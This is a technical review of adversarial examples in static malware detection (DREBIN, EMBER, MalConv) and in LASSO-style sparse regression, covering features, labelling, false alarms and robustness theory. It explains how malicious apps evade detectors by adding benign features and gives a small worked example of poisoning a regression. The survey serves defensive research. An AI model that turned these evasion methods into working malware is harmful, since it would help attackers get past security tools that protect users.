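# Adversarial examples in malware detection and sparse regression

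## Malware detectors, sparse regression and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model trained on data give a wrong output. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where changes to pixels too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. The same problem arises in malware detection and sparse regression, whose literatures are largely separate. A malware detector classifies files as malicious or harmless, so people who write malware have a reason to alter a file until the detector classifies it as harmless. Sparse regression is a statistical method that picks, from many candidate variables, the few that best account for an outcome, and small changes to the data can make it pick the wrong ones.

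### What a static detector takes as input

Antivirus products long relied on signatures, patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that signatures are tedious to write and that encrypting or repacking a file can evade them. Detectors trained by machine learning offered some hope of catching malware that no analyst had examined. In *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, He, Mao and colleagues (2025) divide building and using such a detector into four stages: collecting files, turning each file into numbers (its features), fitting a model to those numbers, and running the model on new files.

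The features can come from static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis reads a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a controlled environment and records its behaviour, which takes more time and computing power. Most learned detectors are static for that reason, and a static detector can also stop a file before it executes. Research on static detectors uses three main representations.

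The standard representation of Android apps comes from *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). Every app contains compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares what the app needs from the phone. DREBIN collects four sets of strings from the manifest (hardware components, requested permissions, app components, and the system messages the app listens for) and four from the code (restricted system calls, permissions the code uses, suspicious system calls, and network addresses). Across some 129,000 apps, this gave about 545,000 different strings. The vector for an app has one position for each string, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise, so almost all positions are 0. For example, an app that can send text messages has a 1 at the position for the permission SEND_SMS.

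The DREBIN model is a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes. Fitting gives each string $s$ a weight $w_s$, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

The detector flags the app if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to expensive numbers, the five strings that contributed most added 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50 to the score, for a total of 3.55. At least four of them concern text messaging or telephony. Strings typical of harmless apps have negative weights and lower the score, which makes it easy to manipulate.

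Windows programs come in the Portable Executable format, in which headers describe the file and sections hold its code and data. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes each of 1.1 million such files with eight groups of features. Five groups require parsing the file: general information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the properties of each section. The other three are a count of each byte value, a joint count of byte values and local randomness (entropy), and statistics about readable text. The paper's example is a file of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions and contains 170 readable strings, none of them a web address. Function names aren't numbers, so a hash function assigns each name to one of 1,024 bins. Each file becomes a vector of 2,351 numbers, and Anderson and Roth trained an ensemble of decision trees on these vectors. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak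 and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the vector to 2,568 numbers, adding among other things details of digital signatures and 88 features for parsing errors and warnings.

The third representation is the file's raw bytes. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that takes sequences of up to about two million bytes and needs no hand-designed features. MalConv maps each byte value to a learned vector, slides filters along the sequence, keeps each filter's strongest response, and computes a score from those responses. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv for ten days on the files behind their own dataset, and it did slightly worse than their decision trees. More recent raw-byte detectors use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) built one in *Bytes to Threats* that reached 98.35%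 accuracy using only the first 50,000 bytes of each file.

These choices determine how a change to a file can affect its score. Adding one permission changes a single 0 to a 1 in the DREBIN vector. Adding a block of data to a Windows program changes several EMBER feature groups at once, because it changes both the file size and the byte counts. If a network reads only the first 50,000 bytes of a file, changes after that point have no effect on the score.

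### Labels and false alarms

To fit a detector, researchers need labeled files, and expert analysis of every file would take far too long. Most rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through about 70 antivirus products and returns separate verdicts, which users must combine themselves. Arp and colleagues called an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. Anderson and Roth required more than 40 products to flag a file, and labeled a file harmless only if none did. Joyce and colleagues rescanned files at least 30 days after their first appearance, required detections from at least five products without known business ties, and discarded files with one to four detections. For Android, *MH-1M* (2025) recommends a threshold of four, which *LAMDA* (2025) also describes as a common compromise, because a higher threshold makes labels more reliable but leaves less data.

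These verdicts are less stable than they look. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 50 of them counted a file as malicious if one product flagged it. They then had 65 products rescan 14,423 files daily for over a year. More than half of all verdict changes reversed the next day.

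A strict labelling rule also leaves mostly malware that is easy to recognise, which is why Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively "easy". Their trees detected 98.2% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. The comparable figure for Joyce and colleagues, who used a looser rule and newer files, was 94.5%. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. A random harmless file outscored a random malicious one about 0.3% of the time on ordinary test files, and 4.6% of the time when the malicious files were the ones initially missed.

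Detectors also become outdated through concept drift, a change over time in the files they are used on, which makes older training data less representative. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found in *More Is Never Less* that, in one four-year collection of Android apps, 85% of the distinct DREBIN strings in the later period had never occurred in the training year. A model with a fixed list of strings from that year has no input feature for the new ones.

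False alarms constrain all of these designs. A detector gives each file a score, and whoever deploys it sets the threshold for flagging a file. Lowering the threshold catches more malware (a higher detection rate, or recall) but also flags more harmless files (a higher false-positive rate). Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones in ordinary use, so even a small false-positive rate produces many errors. DREBIN caught 94% of malware with 1% false positives. At those rates, a detector run on a million files, 100 of them malicious, would raise 94 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this base-rate problem as a main cause of exhaustion among security analysts, and cites one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts led back to a real attack.

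The usual summary score, F1, can hide the problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall. The detector just described has an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that is half malware, but 0.02 on the million files.

Arp and colleagues considered a false-positive rate of 1% tolerable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so that rate would produce about one false alarm for every two or three phones. Desktop computers hold many more files, and Joyce and colleagues say many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%. The test laboratory AV-Comparatives is stricter still. Its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) allowed a product ten false alarms on the entire set of clean files before it lost points. Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer was accurate overall but wrongly flagged 253 of 13,022 harmless files, or 1.94%. The rate was 14.24%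 among files with the highest entropy, which is typically a sign of compression or encryption, because legitimate software also compresses its contents. Defenders can therefore do very little to make evasion harder by treating more files as suspect without raising too many false alarms.

### Sparse regression and the variables it selects

Suppose a researcher has measured an outcome, such as blood pressure, in $n$ patients, along with the activity of $p$ genes in each. The linear model is

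$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ holds the $n$ outcomes, $X$ is the $n \times p$ table of measurements, $\beta$ holds one unknown coefficient per gene, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Ordinary least squares chooses the $\beta$ with the smallest squared error. With more genes than patients that recipe breaks down, because infinitely many choices of $\beta$ fit equally well. Sparse regression gets around this by assuming that most coefficients are zero.

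The standard method is the LASSO, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It chooses

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of coefficient size. A variable gets a non-zero coefficient only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. When the variables are standardised and uncorrelated, the LASSO calculates each coefficient from $z_j = x_j^\top y / n$, the association between variable $j$ and the outcome. It shrinks $z_j$ towards zero by $\lambda$, and sets the coefficient to exactly zero if $|z_j|$ is no larger than $\lambda$. With $z = (3,\ 0.8,\ -0.4)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the coefficients are $(2.5,\ 0.3,\ 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$ they are $(2,\ 0,\ 0)$. Analysts commonly choose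 $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data for many values of $\lambda$ and keeping one that predicts the rest well.

The support is the set of variables with non-zero coefficients, here the first two variables at $\lambda = 0.5$ and only the first at $\lambda = 1$. In much scientific work, the support matters more than the predictions. A geneticist who fits a LASSO may conclude that the selected genes are the ones connected with the disease and use that list to decide what to test in the laboratory. Good prediction alone does not justify that conclusion. If two genes rise and fall together, they predict about equally well, and the LASSO may keep one and drop the other only because of chance variation in the sample.

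Two variants of the LASSO select correlated variables together. In the group LASSO (Ming Yuan and Yi Lin, 2006), the analyst defines the groups beforehand, such as all genes in one biological pathway. The penalty applies to the length of each group's coefficient vector, so a whole group enters or leaves the model at once. OSCAR (Howard Bondell and Brian Reich, 2008) does not need predefined groups. It adds a term to the LASSO penalty that, for every pair of coefficients, penalizes only the one with the larger absolute value. Raising the smaller coefficient to the size of the larger does not increase the pair's contribution to this term, so strongly correlated variables tend to get coefficients of identical size.

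### Kinds of attack and how to measure them

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that an already fitted model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker can evade DREBIN by adding enough harmless-looking strings to a malicious app to bring its score below $t$. Poisoning means changing the data used to fit a model so that the fitted model is wrong. In the three-variable LASSO above, for instance, the third variable stays out of the support at $\lambda = 0.5$ because its association with the outcome is only $-0.4$. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 times each patient's value of the third variable from that patient's outcome moves the association to $-0.6$. The variable then enters the support with coefficient $-0.1$, and the other two coefficients do not change.

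In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, such as every weight in DREBIN. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker without the parameters can use a transfer attack, computing the change on a substitute model and then applying it to the real target. Li and colleagues concluded from the literature that transfer attacks depend heavily on knowing which features the defender uses.

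A norm budget limits the size of the change. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the altered and the original vector. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the entries that change, $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change. They can rank the same changes quite differently:

| Change | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
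|---|---|---|---|---|
| One string added to an app | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine strings added to an app | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 10,000 pixel values shifted by 0.01 each | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

An $\ell_\infty$ budget suits images because it keeps every pixel close to its original value. It is useless for present-or-absent features, since a budget below 1 forbids every change and a budget of 1 permits them all. Studies of Android detectors therefore tend to count changed features. The main limit on a malware author is that the altered file must still work, not that a person must find it indistinguishable from the original. Li and colleagues give the example of an app that fails when it runs because a permission its code uses has been removed from its manifest.

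Feature-space attacks edit the numbers a model receives without checking that a real file could produce them, while problem-space attacks edit the file itself and must leave it working. Many attacks of both kinds are additive, meaning that they only add content, so the malicious parts stay intact. Attacks on a detector are usually measured by their success rate, which is the share of previously detected malware that passes as harmless after alteration. If a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files and 27 of those 90 pass after alteration, the success rate is 27/90, or 30%.

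Three terms for defences also recur. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that have already been attacked, such as malicious apps with harmless strings added. A monotone classifier is a detector whose malware score can never fall when features are added, such as a DREBIN model with no negative weights. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's output on a given input. For a DREBIN-style sum, the proof can be simple arithmetic. If an app scores 2 above the threshold and no single change can lower its score by more than 0.3, six changes cannot bring it below the threshold.

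### One altered file or an altered model

An attacker who targets a malware detector usually changes one file after the detector has been trained, which leaves the detector and its answers on all other files unchanged. In sparse regression, the attacker usually changes $X$ or $y$ before anyone fits the model, so the fitted model itself is wrong, and so is the list of selected variables that others rely on. Attackers can also poison a malware detector's training data, but Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* that researchers have examined this less because they consider it unlikely that attackers can reach that data.

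The two cases also differ in how researchers can tell whether an attack has succeeded. A malicious file remains malicious after additions that don't change its behaviour, and researchers can check this by running it. In sparse regression on real scientific data, nobody knows the true support. Researchers must either simulate data from coefficients they chose or use the support estimated from the untouched data as the reference, which may already be wrong.

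### Early history

The field began with spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed how a spammer would alter messages in response to a learned filter. A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested what they called "good word" attacks, in which the spammer adds words common in legitimate mail. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. Herzog and colleagues connect this result to current Android detectors, which also record which items a sample contains and ignore their order. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems, separating attacks on training data from attacks on finished models. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient of a detector's score, the direction in which it changes fastest,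 instead of guessing which changes would work. The inputs they computed evaded support vector machines and neural networks, with malicious PDF files as a test case. Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted their results on deep image networks in December 2013, and the conference version followed in 2014. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, say that many surveys wrongly date the start of the field to 2014.

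## Theory: how many small changes add up in a weighted sum

DREBIN and linear regression both compute a weighted sum of their inputs, and one short calculation gives the distance that a limited change can move such a sum. Let the score be $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and suppose an attacker may move each input up or down by at most $\varepsilon$. Moving input $i$ by $\Delta x_i$ moves the score by $w_i \Delta x_i$, which is at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$. The attacker reaches this maximum on every input at once by moving inputs with positive weights up and inputs with negative weights down. Therefore

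$$\max_{\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; w \cdot (x + \Delta x) - w \cdot x \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each change contributes only 0.0005, but together they move the score by 5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why image classifiers fail on changes too small to see. For a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, the possible shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

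Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less. If each of the 10,000 inputs moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2 = 0.05$, a hundredth of the attacker's. A model can therefore handle noisy inputs well and still fail under attack. Training on noise helps little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits with random noise added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%.

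For linear classifiers the calculation is exact, and the measured effect is large. Goodfellow and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues needed a change of only 0.12 to reduce a linear support vector machine's accuracy on the same two digits from 98.2% to 0%. To limit the number of terms an attacker could change, they then rewrote each image as a combination of wavelets (small wave-shaped patterns) and kept only the largest 2% of the coefficients before classifying. Accuracy under attack rose to 97.3%, or 94.6% if the attacker knew about this filter, as one would expect if the damage comes from adding up many terms.

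Other norm budgets lead to other measures of the weights. Each budget has a matching measure, its dual norm, which gives the largest shift per unit of budget:

| Limit on the change | Attacker's best use of it | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Each input moves by at most $\varepsilon$ ($\ell_\infty$) | Move every input by $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ |
| Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ ($\ell_2$) | Move each input in proportion to its weight | $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$ |
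| Total change at most $\varepsilon$ ($\ell_1$) | Spend everything on the input with the largest weight | $\varepsilon \max_i \lvert w_i \rvert$ |

### Added features that cancel or outweigh the evidence

For present-or-absent features, a useful measure of the attack's size is the number of features added, $k$. The score can fall by at most the combined magnitude of the $k$ most negative weights among features the file lacks. Suppose a file's malicious features give it a score of $+3$, and the detector flags scores above zero. Adding forty harmless features with weights of $-0.08$ lowers the score by 3.2, to $-0.2$, though each addition offsets less than 3% of the original score. Unlike in the image case, the attacker can run out of useful features to add. If the available negative weights total less than 3 in magnitude, no number of additions will get the file past the detector.

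One might hope that a neural network, which can learn combinations of features, would not be so easy to outvote. But its first layer is a sum as well, as Herzog and colleagues show for DeepDrebin, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each that reads the same kind of vector as DREBIN. The first layer multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ with one column $w_s$ for every string $s$. Since $x$ contains only zeros and ones, the multiplication drops the columns of absent strings and adds up the rest:

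$$W_1 x = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

Each column holds 200 numbers, so the layer computes 200 sums. It then adds a constant to each sum and replaces negative results with zero. Herzog and colleagues call each result a channel. A channel has malware polarity if raising it raises the malware score on average over the training data, and benign polarity if raising it lowers the average score.

Added strings can defeat such a network in two ways. In a toy network with one channel of each polarity, the score is the malware channel minus the benign channel. A malicious app with values 1.2 and 0.5 therefore scores 0.7. If the attacker adds four strings that each contribute $-0.3$ to the malware channel, that channel drops to zero and the score to $-0.5$. This is called cancellation. The evidence is lost in the sum, and later layers cannot recover it. The attacker could instead add eight strings that each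 contribute $+0.1$ to the benign channel. The malware channel stays at 1.2, but the benign channel rises to 1.3 and outweighs it. Herzog and colleagues call this accumulation, because many weak contributions add up to the same value as a few strong ones.

Attacks on trained networks can both weaken malicious evidence and add benign evidence. When Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin, the share of malware-polarity channels that were active fell from 28% to 13%. They also built a network in which each channel records only the largest contribution from any single string, so that additions can never lower it. Attacks left this network's malware-polarity channels unchanged but raised the active share of benign-polarity channels from 63% to 71%. An attacker who knew the model still got through with about 96% of the malware it had detected before the attack, because benign evidence could still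 offset malicious evidence in the later layers. Monotone classifiers prevent both effects. This derivation does not cover ensembles of decision trees, which test features one at a time instead of adding them, but the same attack also evaded all the ordinary tree ensembles in the comparison.

It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond the first layer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave almost linearly around any given input, and that this explains their adversarial examples. Their evidence was a fast attack that treats the network as linear and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. The attack worked on a wide variety of networks. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by computing where a network switches from one linear piece to another along the straight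 path from an image to its adversarial version. The path crossed many pieces, significantly more than paths in random directions did. So a linear approximation is good enough to find adversarial examples for deep networks, but it is doubtful that linearity explains why they exist.

### The worst-case error of a regression

In regression the weights are the coefficients $\beta$, and the attacker wants to make the prediction error as large as possible. Since $\varepsilon$ already stands for noise there, the literature writes $\delta$ for the largest change to any one input. Take a patient with outcome $y$ and measurements $x$, and let $e = y - x \cdot \beta$ be the error before any change. By the argument above, the attacker can shift the prediction by any amount $r$ between $-\delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1$ and $+\delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1$. The new error is $e - r$, and its square is largest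 when $r$ has its full size and the opposite sign to $e$:

$$\max_{\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty \le \delta} \big(y - (x + \Delta x) \cdot \beta\big)^2 = \big(|y - x \cdot \beta| + \delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1\big)^2$$

For $\beta = (2, -1, 0)$, an error of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the prediction can move by 0.3, which can raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive this formula for the other norm budgets too, and use it to show how a model can become both more accurate and more fragile. In a version of their example, the outcome $y$ has variance 1, and each of $m$ inputs equals $y/\sqrt{m}$ plus independent noise of variance $1/m$. Giving every input the coefficient $1/\sqrt{m}$ averages out the noise, so the mean squared error is only $1/m$. But the absolute coefficients add up to $\sqrt{m}$,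 so an attacker can move the prediction by $\delta\sqrt{m}$. With 100 inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the ordinary error is a hundred times smaller, but the attacker can move the prediction by 1, and the worst-case squared error is higher than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

Even for a linear model, whether high dimension is a weakness depends on the type of attack budget and the scale of the inputs. In this example, each input shrinks as $m$ grows, so a change of 0.01 is about 7% of a typical input's size when there are 100 inputs and about 70% when there are 10,000. Under a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, the largest possible change in the output does not grow with $m$, because the Euclidean length of the coefficients is always 1. In another of Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, adding features made a regression steadily more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks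 but less vulnerable to $\ell_2$ attacks once there were more features than observations.

### Why training against such changes gives sparse solutions

Adversarial training of a linear regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the average worst-case error,

$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i - x_i \cdot \beta| + \delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1\big)^2$$

Training a deep network to resist attacks requires searching for an attack on every training example at every step. For a weighted sum, the formula gives the solution to the attacker's problem directly, so training becomes a convex problem that standard software can solve.

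The solutions contain exact zeros, for much the same reason as in the LASSO. Suppose variable $j$ currently has a coefficient of zero. Write $e_i$ for the residuals (the errors on the training data), assume none is exactly zero, and let $a_i = |e_i| + \delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1$ be their worst-case sizes. Moving the coefficient slightly away from zero can improve the fit, but it also gives the attacker one more input to exploit. Comparing the two rates of change shows that the coefficient stays at zero if

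$$\frac{\big|\sum_i a_i \, \mathrm{sign}(e_i) \, x_{ij}\big|}{\sum_i a_i} \le \delta$$

The left side is a weighted average that measures how closely variable $j$ is related to what the model has not yet explained. An attacker who can move every entry by $\delta$ can change this average by up to $\delta$. If the average is no larger than $\delta$, the attacker can reduce it to zero, so the variable is not worth using. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the penalty involves $\lVert \beta \rVert_2$ instead. As long as other coefficients are non-zero, a very small new coefficient adds almost nothing to this penalty, so exact zeros are rare.

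Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön drew attention to this sparsity in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), having found no clear earlier reference to it. They used a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables such as age, body mass index and blood measurements, and disease progression after a year as the outcome. As they varied $\delta$, the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training entered and left the model much as LASSO coefficients do when $\lambda$ varies. The coefficients from $\ell_2$ training resembled those of ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients and rarely sets any to zero. But the $\ell_2$-trained coefficients all dropped to zero together at a $\delta$ of about 0.3, while the ridge coefficients shrank gradually.

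### The LASSO as a robust regression

The link between sparsity and robustness is older than adversarial training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, considered an analyst whose table $X$ contains errors, possibly malicious ones. Each column holds one variable, and the errors in column $j$, taken together over all patients, have Euclidean length at most $c_j$. The analyst wants the coefficients with the smallest worst-case residual. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any $\beta$,

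$$\max_{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert_2 \le c_j \text{ for all } j} \lVert y - (X + \Delta)\beta \rVert_2 \;=\; \lVert y - X\beta \rVert_2 + \sum_j c_j |\beta_j|$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change to column $j$. The proof takes two steps. Changing column $j$ by $\Delta_j$ changes the residual vector by $-\beta_j \Delta_j$, whose length is at most $c_j |\beta_j|$, so the residual cannot grow by more than the sum of these lengths. It does grow by exactly that much if the attacker pushes every column along the direction of the current residual, with the sign chosen so that each push lengthens it.

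Minimising the right side with the same $c$ for every column gives the square-root LASSO, which uses the length of the residual vector where the LASSO uses its square. The two methods give the same solutions at different values of the penalty, so a LASSO solution also solves a robust regression problem. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the theorem as a standard result. The theorem gives the penalty a physical meaning, since someone who knows how inaccurate a gene's measurements are can set that gene's penalty to match. Xu and colleagues also derived sparsity from the theorem. A variable gets a coefficient of zero if a change of length $c$ can make it orthogonal to the outcome and to all the variables in the model. The condition for adversarial training is similar, in that a variable drops out if a permitted change could make it useless.

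Adversarial training limits the change to each row, which is one patient's record, while the theorem of Xu and colleagues limits the change to each column. If no entry changes by more than $\delta$, then no column changes by more than $\delta\sqrt{n}$, but a column limit of that size also lets the attacker concentrate the changes on a few patients. Suppose two patients have residuals of 3 and 1, and $\delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1 = 1$. Under the row limit, the residuals become 4 and 2, and the mean squared error rises from 5 to 10. Under the column limit, the attacker makes most of the change where the residual is larger, shifting the first prediction by about 1.34 and the second by 0.45, and the mean squared error rises to about 10.5.

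*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) puts the square-root LASSO and adversarial training into one family. The attacker can choose a separate limit $t_i$ for each patient $i$, as long as the average of $t_i^r$ is at most $\delta^r$. Setting $r = 2$ gives the square-root LASSO. As $r$ grows, the constraint restricts uneven limits more tightly, and as $r \to \infty$ every patient has the same limit $\delta$, which gives adversarial training.

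### Where adversarial training and the LASSO agree and part

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out when the two methods give the same coefficients. Multiplying out the square in the adversarial objective gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \;+\; 2\delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i| \;+\; \delta^2 \lVert \beta \rVert_1^2$$

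The middle term is a LASSO penalty whose strength depends on the average absolute residual, which normally changes with $\beta$. Suppose that all outcomes are positive, every variable has mean zero, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds the actual outcome. Then no residual is negative, so the average absolute residual equals the average outcome and no longer changes with $\beta$. Apart from the squared error, the objective depends on $\beta$ only through $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$, so its solution is also a LASSO solution for some $\lambda$. The diabetes data meet the first two conditions, which explains why the coefficients agreed so closely over part of the range. If the variables are distributed symmetrically around zero, the agreement holds approximately even when the other conditions fail.

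Adversarial training and the LASSO behave differently when there are more variables than observations. Many choices of $\beta$ then fit the data perfectly, noise included. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, for every $\delta$ up to a positive threshold, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training returns the perfect fit with the smallest $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$. The LASSO only approaches such a fit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. A single observation with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ shows why. Adversarial training minimises the square of $|1 - b| + \delta |b|$. Between 0 and 1 this sum is a straight line with slope $\delta - 1$, so the best $b$ is exactly 1 for any $\delta$ below 1 and 0 for any $\delta$ above 1. The LASSO minimises $(1 - b)^2 + \lambda |b|$, which gives $b = 1 - \lambda/2$, so $b$ shrinks smoothly from 1 to 0 as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 2. In simulations with 60 observations and 200 variables,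 the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold as $\delta$ fell.

In this regime, a model trained with $\delta$ below the threshold therefore reproduces all the noise in the training data, so a small $\delta$ does not act as mild regularisation. This can make predictions worse. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic features, well-tuned versions of both methods clearly outperformed the perfect fit, though the gap narrowed as they added more features. Stefansson and colleagues later showed that the square-root LASSO also has such a threshold, which is typically higher than the one for adversarial training. Adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero once $\delta$ reaches $\max_j |\sum_i x_{ij} y_i| / \sum_i |y_i|$, which is the sparsity condition above with $\beta = 0$.

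Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the LASSO. The usual guarantee for the LASSO's prediction error requires a $\lambda$ that grows with the noise, and analysts rarely know how noisy their data are. The corresponding guarantee for adversarial training requires

$$\delta > 3 \, \frac{\lVert X^\top \varepsilon \rVert_\infty}{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert_1}$$

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required $\delta$ stays the same. On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown noise with random numbers, calculated $\delta$ from those, and predicted about as well as a LASSO tuned by cross-validation.

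Later papers have strengthened these guarantees. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved that if the true coefficients are sparse, the prediction error of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. They also analysed a version for grouped variables, which has a better bound when the non-zero coefficients fall into a few groups. Stefansson and colleagues bounded the mean squared prediction error for the whole family of methods between the square-root LASSO and adversarial training. Their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general, where $n$ is the number of samples, and like $1/n$ if the true coefficients are sparse and the variables are not too strongly correlated.

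*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaces general-purpose software with a sequence of ridge regressions, which makes large problems more manageable. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to curved relationships. Here the attacker changes a transformed version of the inputs, in which the curved function becomes linear. The worst-case error again takes the form $(|y - f(x)| + \delta \lVert f \rVert)^2$, where $\lVert f \rVert$ measures the size of the fitted function. If changes to the original inputs are suitably limited, this is an upper bound on the error an attacker could cause by changing those inputs directly.

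### Prediction error and the choice of variables

These results limit the prediction error under bounded changes, but they do not determine which variables the model selects. Suppose two genes have identical measurements in every patient. The coefficients $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ then give the same predictions and have the same $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$, so their worst-case errors are equal under both the row and column budgets, for every $\delta$.

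The order of events also differs from that in poisoning, where the data are altered before the coefficients are fitted. Here the analyst fixes the coefficients first, and the formula gives the worst change for those coefficients. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not limit how far coefficients fitted to altered data can be from the original ones, and their paper ends by proving that a method which favours sparse solutions cannot be stable. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 paper left to future work whether adversarial training selects the right variables.

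## Theory: when sparse regression selects the wrong variables

When two variables are strongly correlated, a very small change in the data can make the LASSO select one instead of the other. Two patients and two genes are enough to produce the effect. Let the genes' measurements be $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.99, 0.141)$. Both vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, and they point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying the earlier LASSO objective by $n$ simplifies the arithmetic, so the task is to minimise

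$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

with $\lambda = 0.99$. Write $r = y - X\beta$ for the residual. At the solution, $x_j \cdot r$ equals $\lambda$ for every variable with a positive coefficient and $-\lambda$ for every variable with a negative one. For all other variables it lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The table checks these conditions for two sets of outcomes, which differ by 0.01 in the second patient.

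| | $y = (1,\ 0.07)$ | $y = (1,\ 0.08)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | $(0.01,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0.01128)$ |
| Residual $r$ | $(0.99,\ 0.07)$ | $(0.98883,\ 0.07841)$ |
| $x_1 \cdot r$ | 0.99 | 0.98883 |
| $x_2 \cdot r$ | 0.98997 | 0.99 |
| Fitted values | $(0.01,\ 0)$ | $(0.01117,\ 0.00159)$ |

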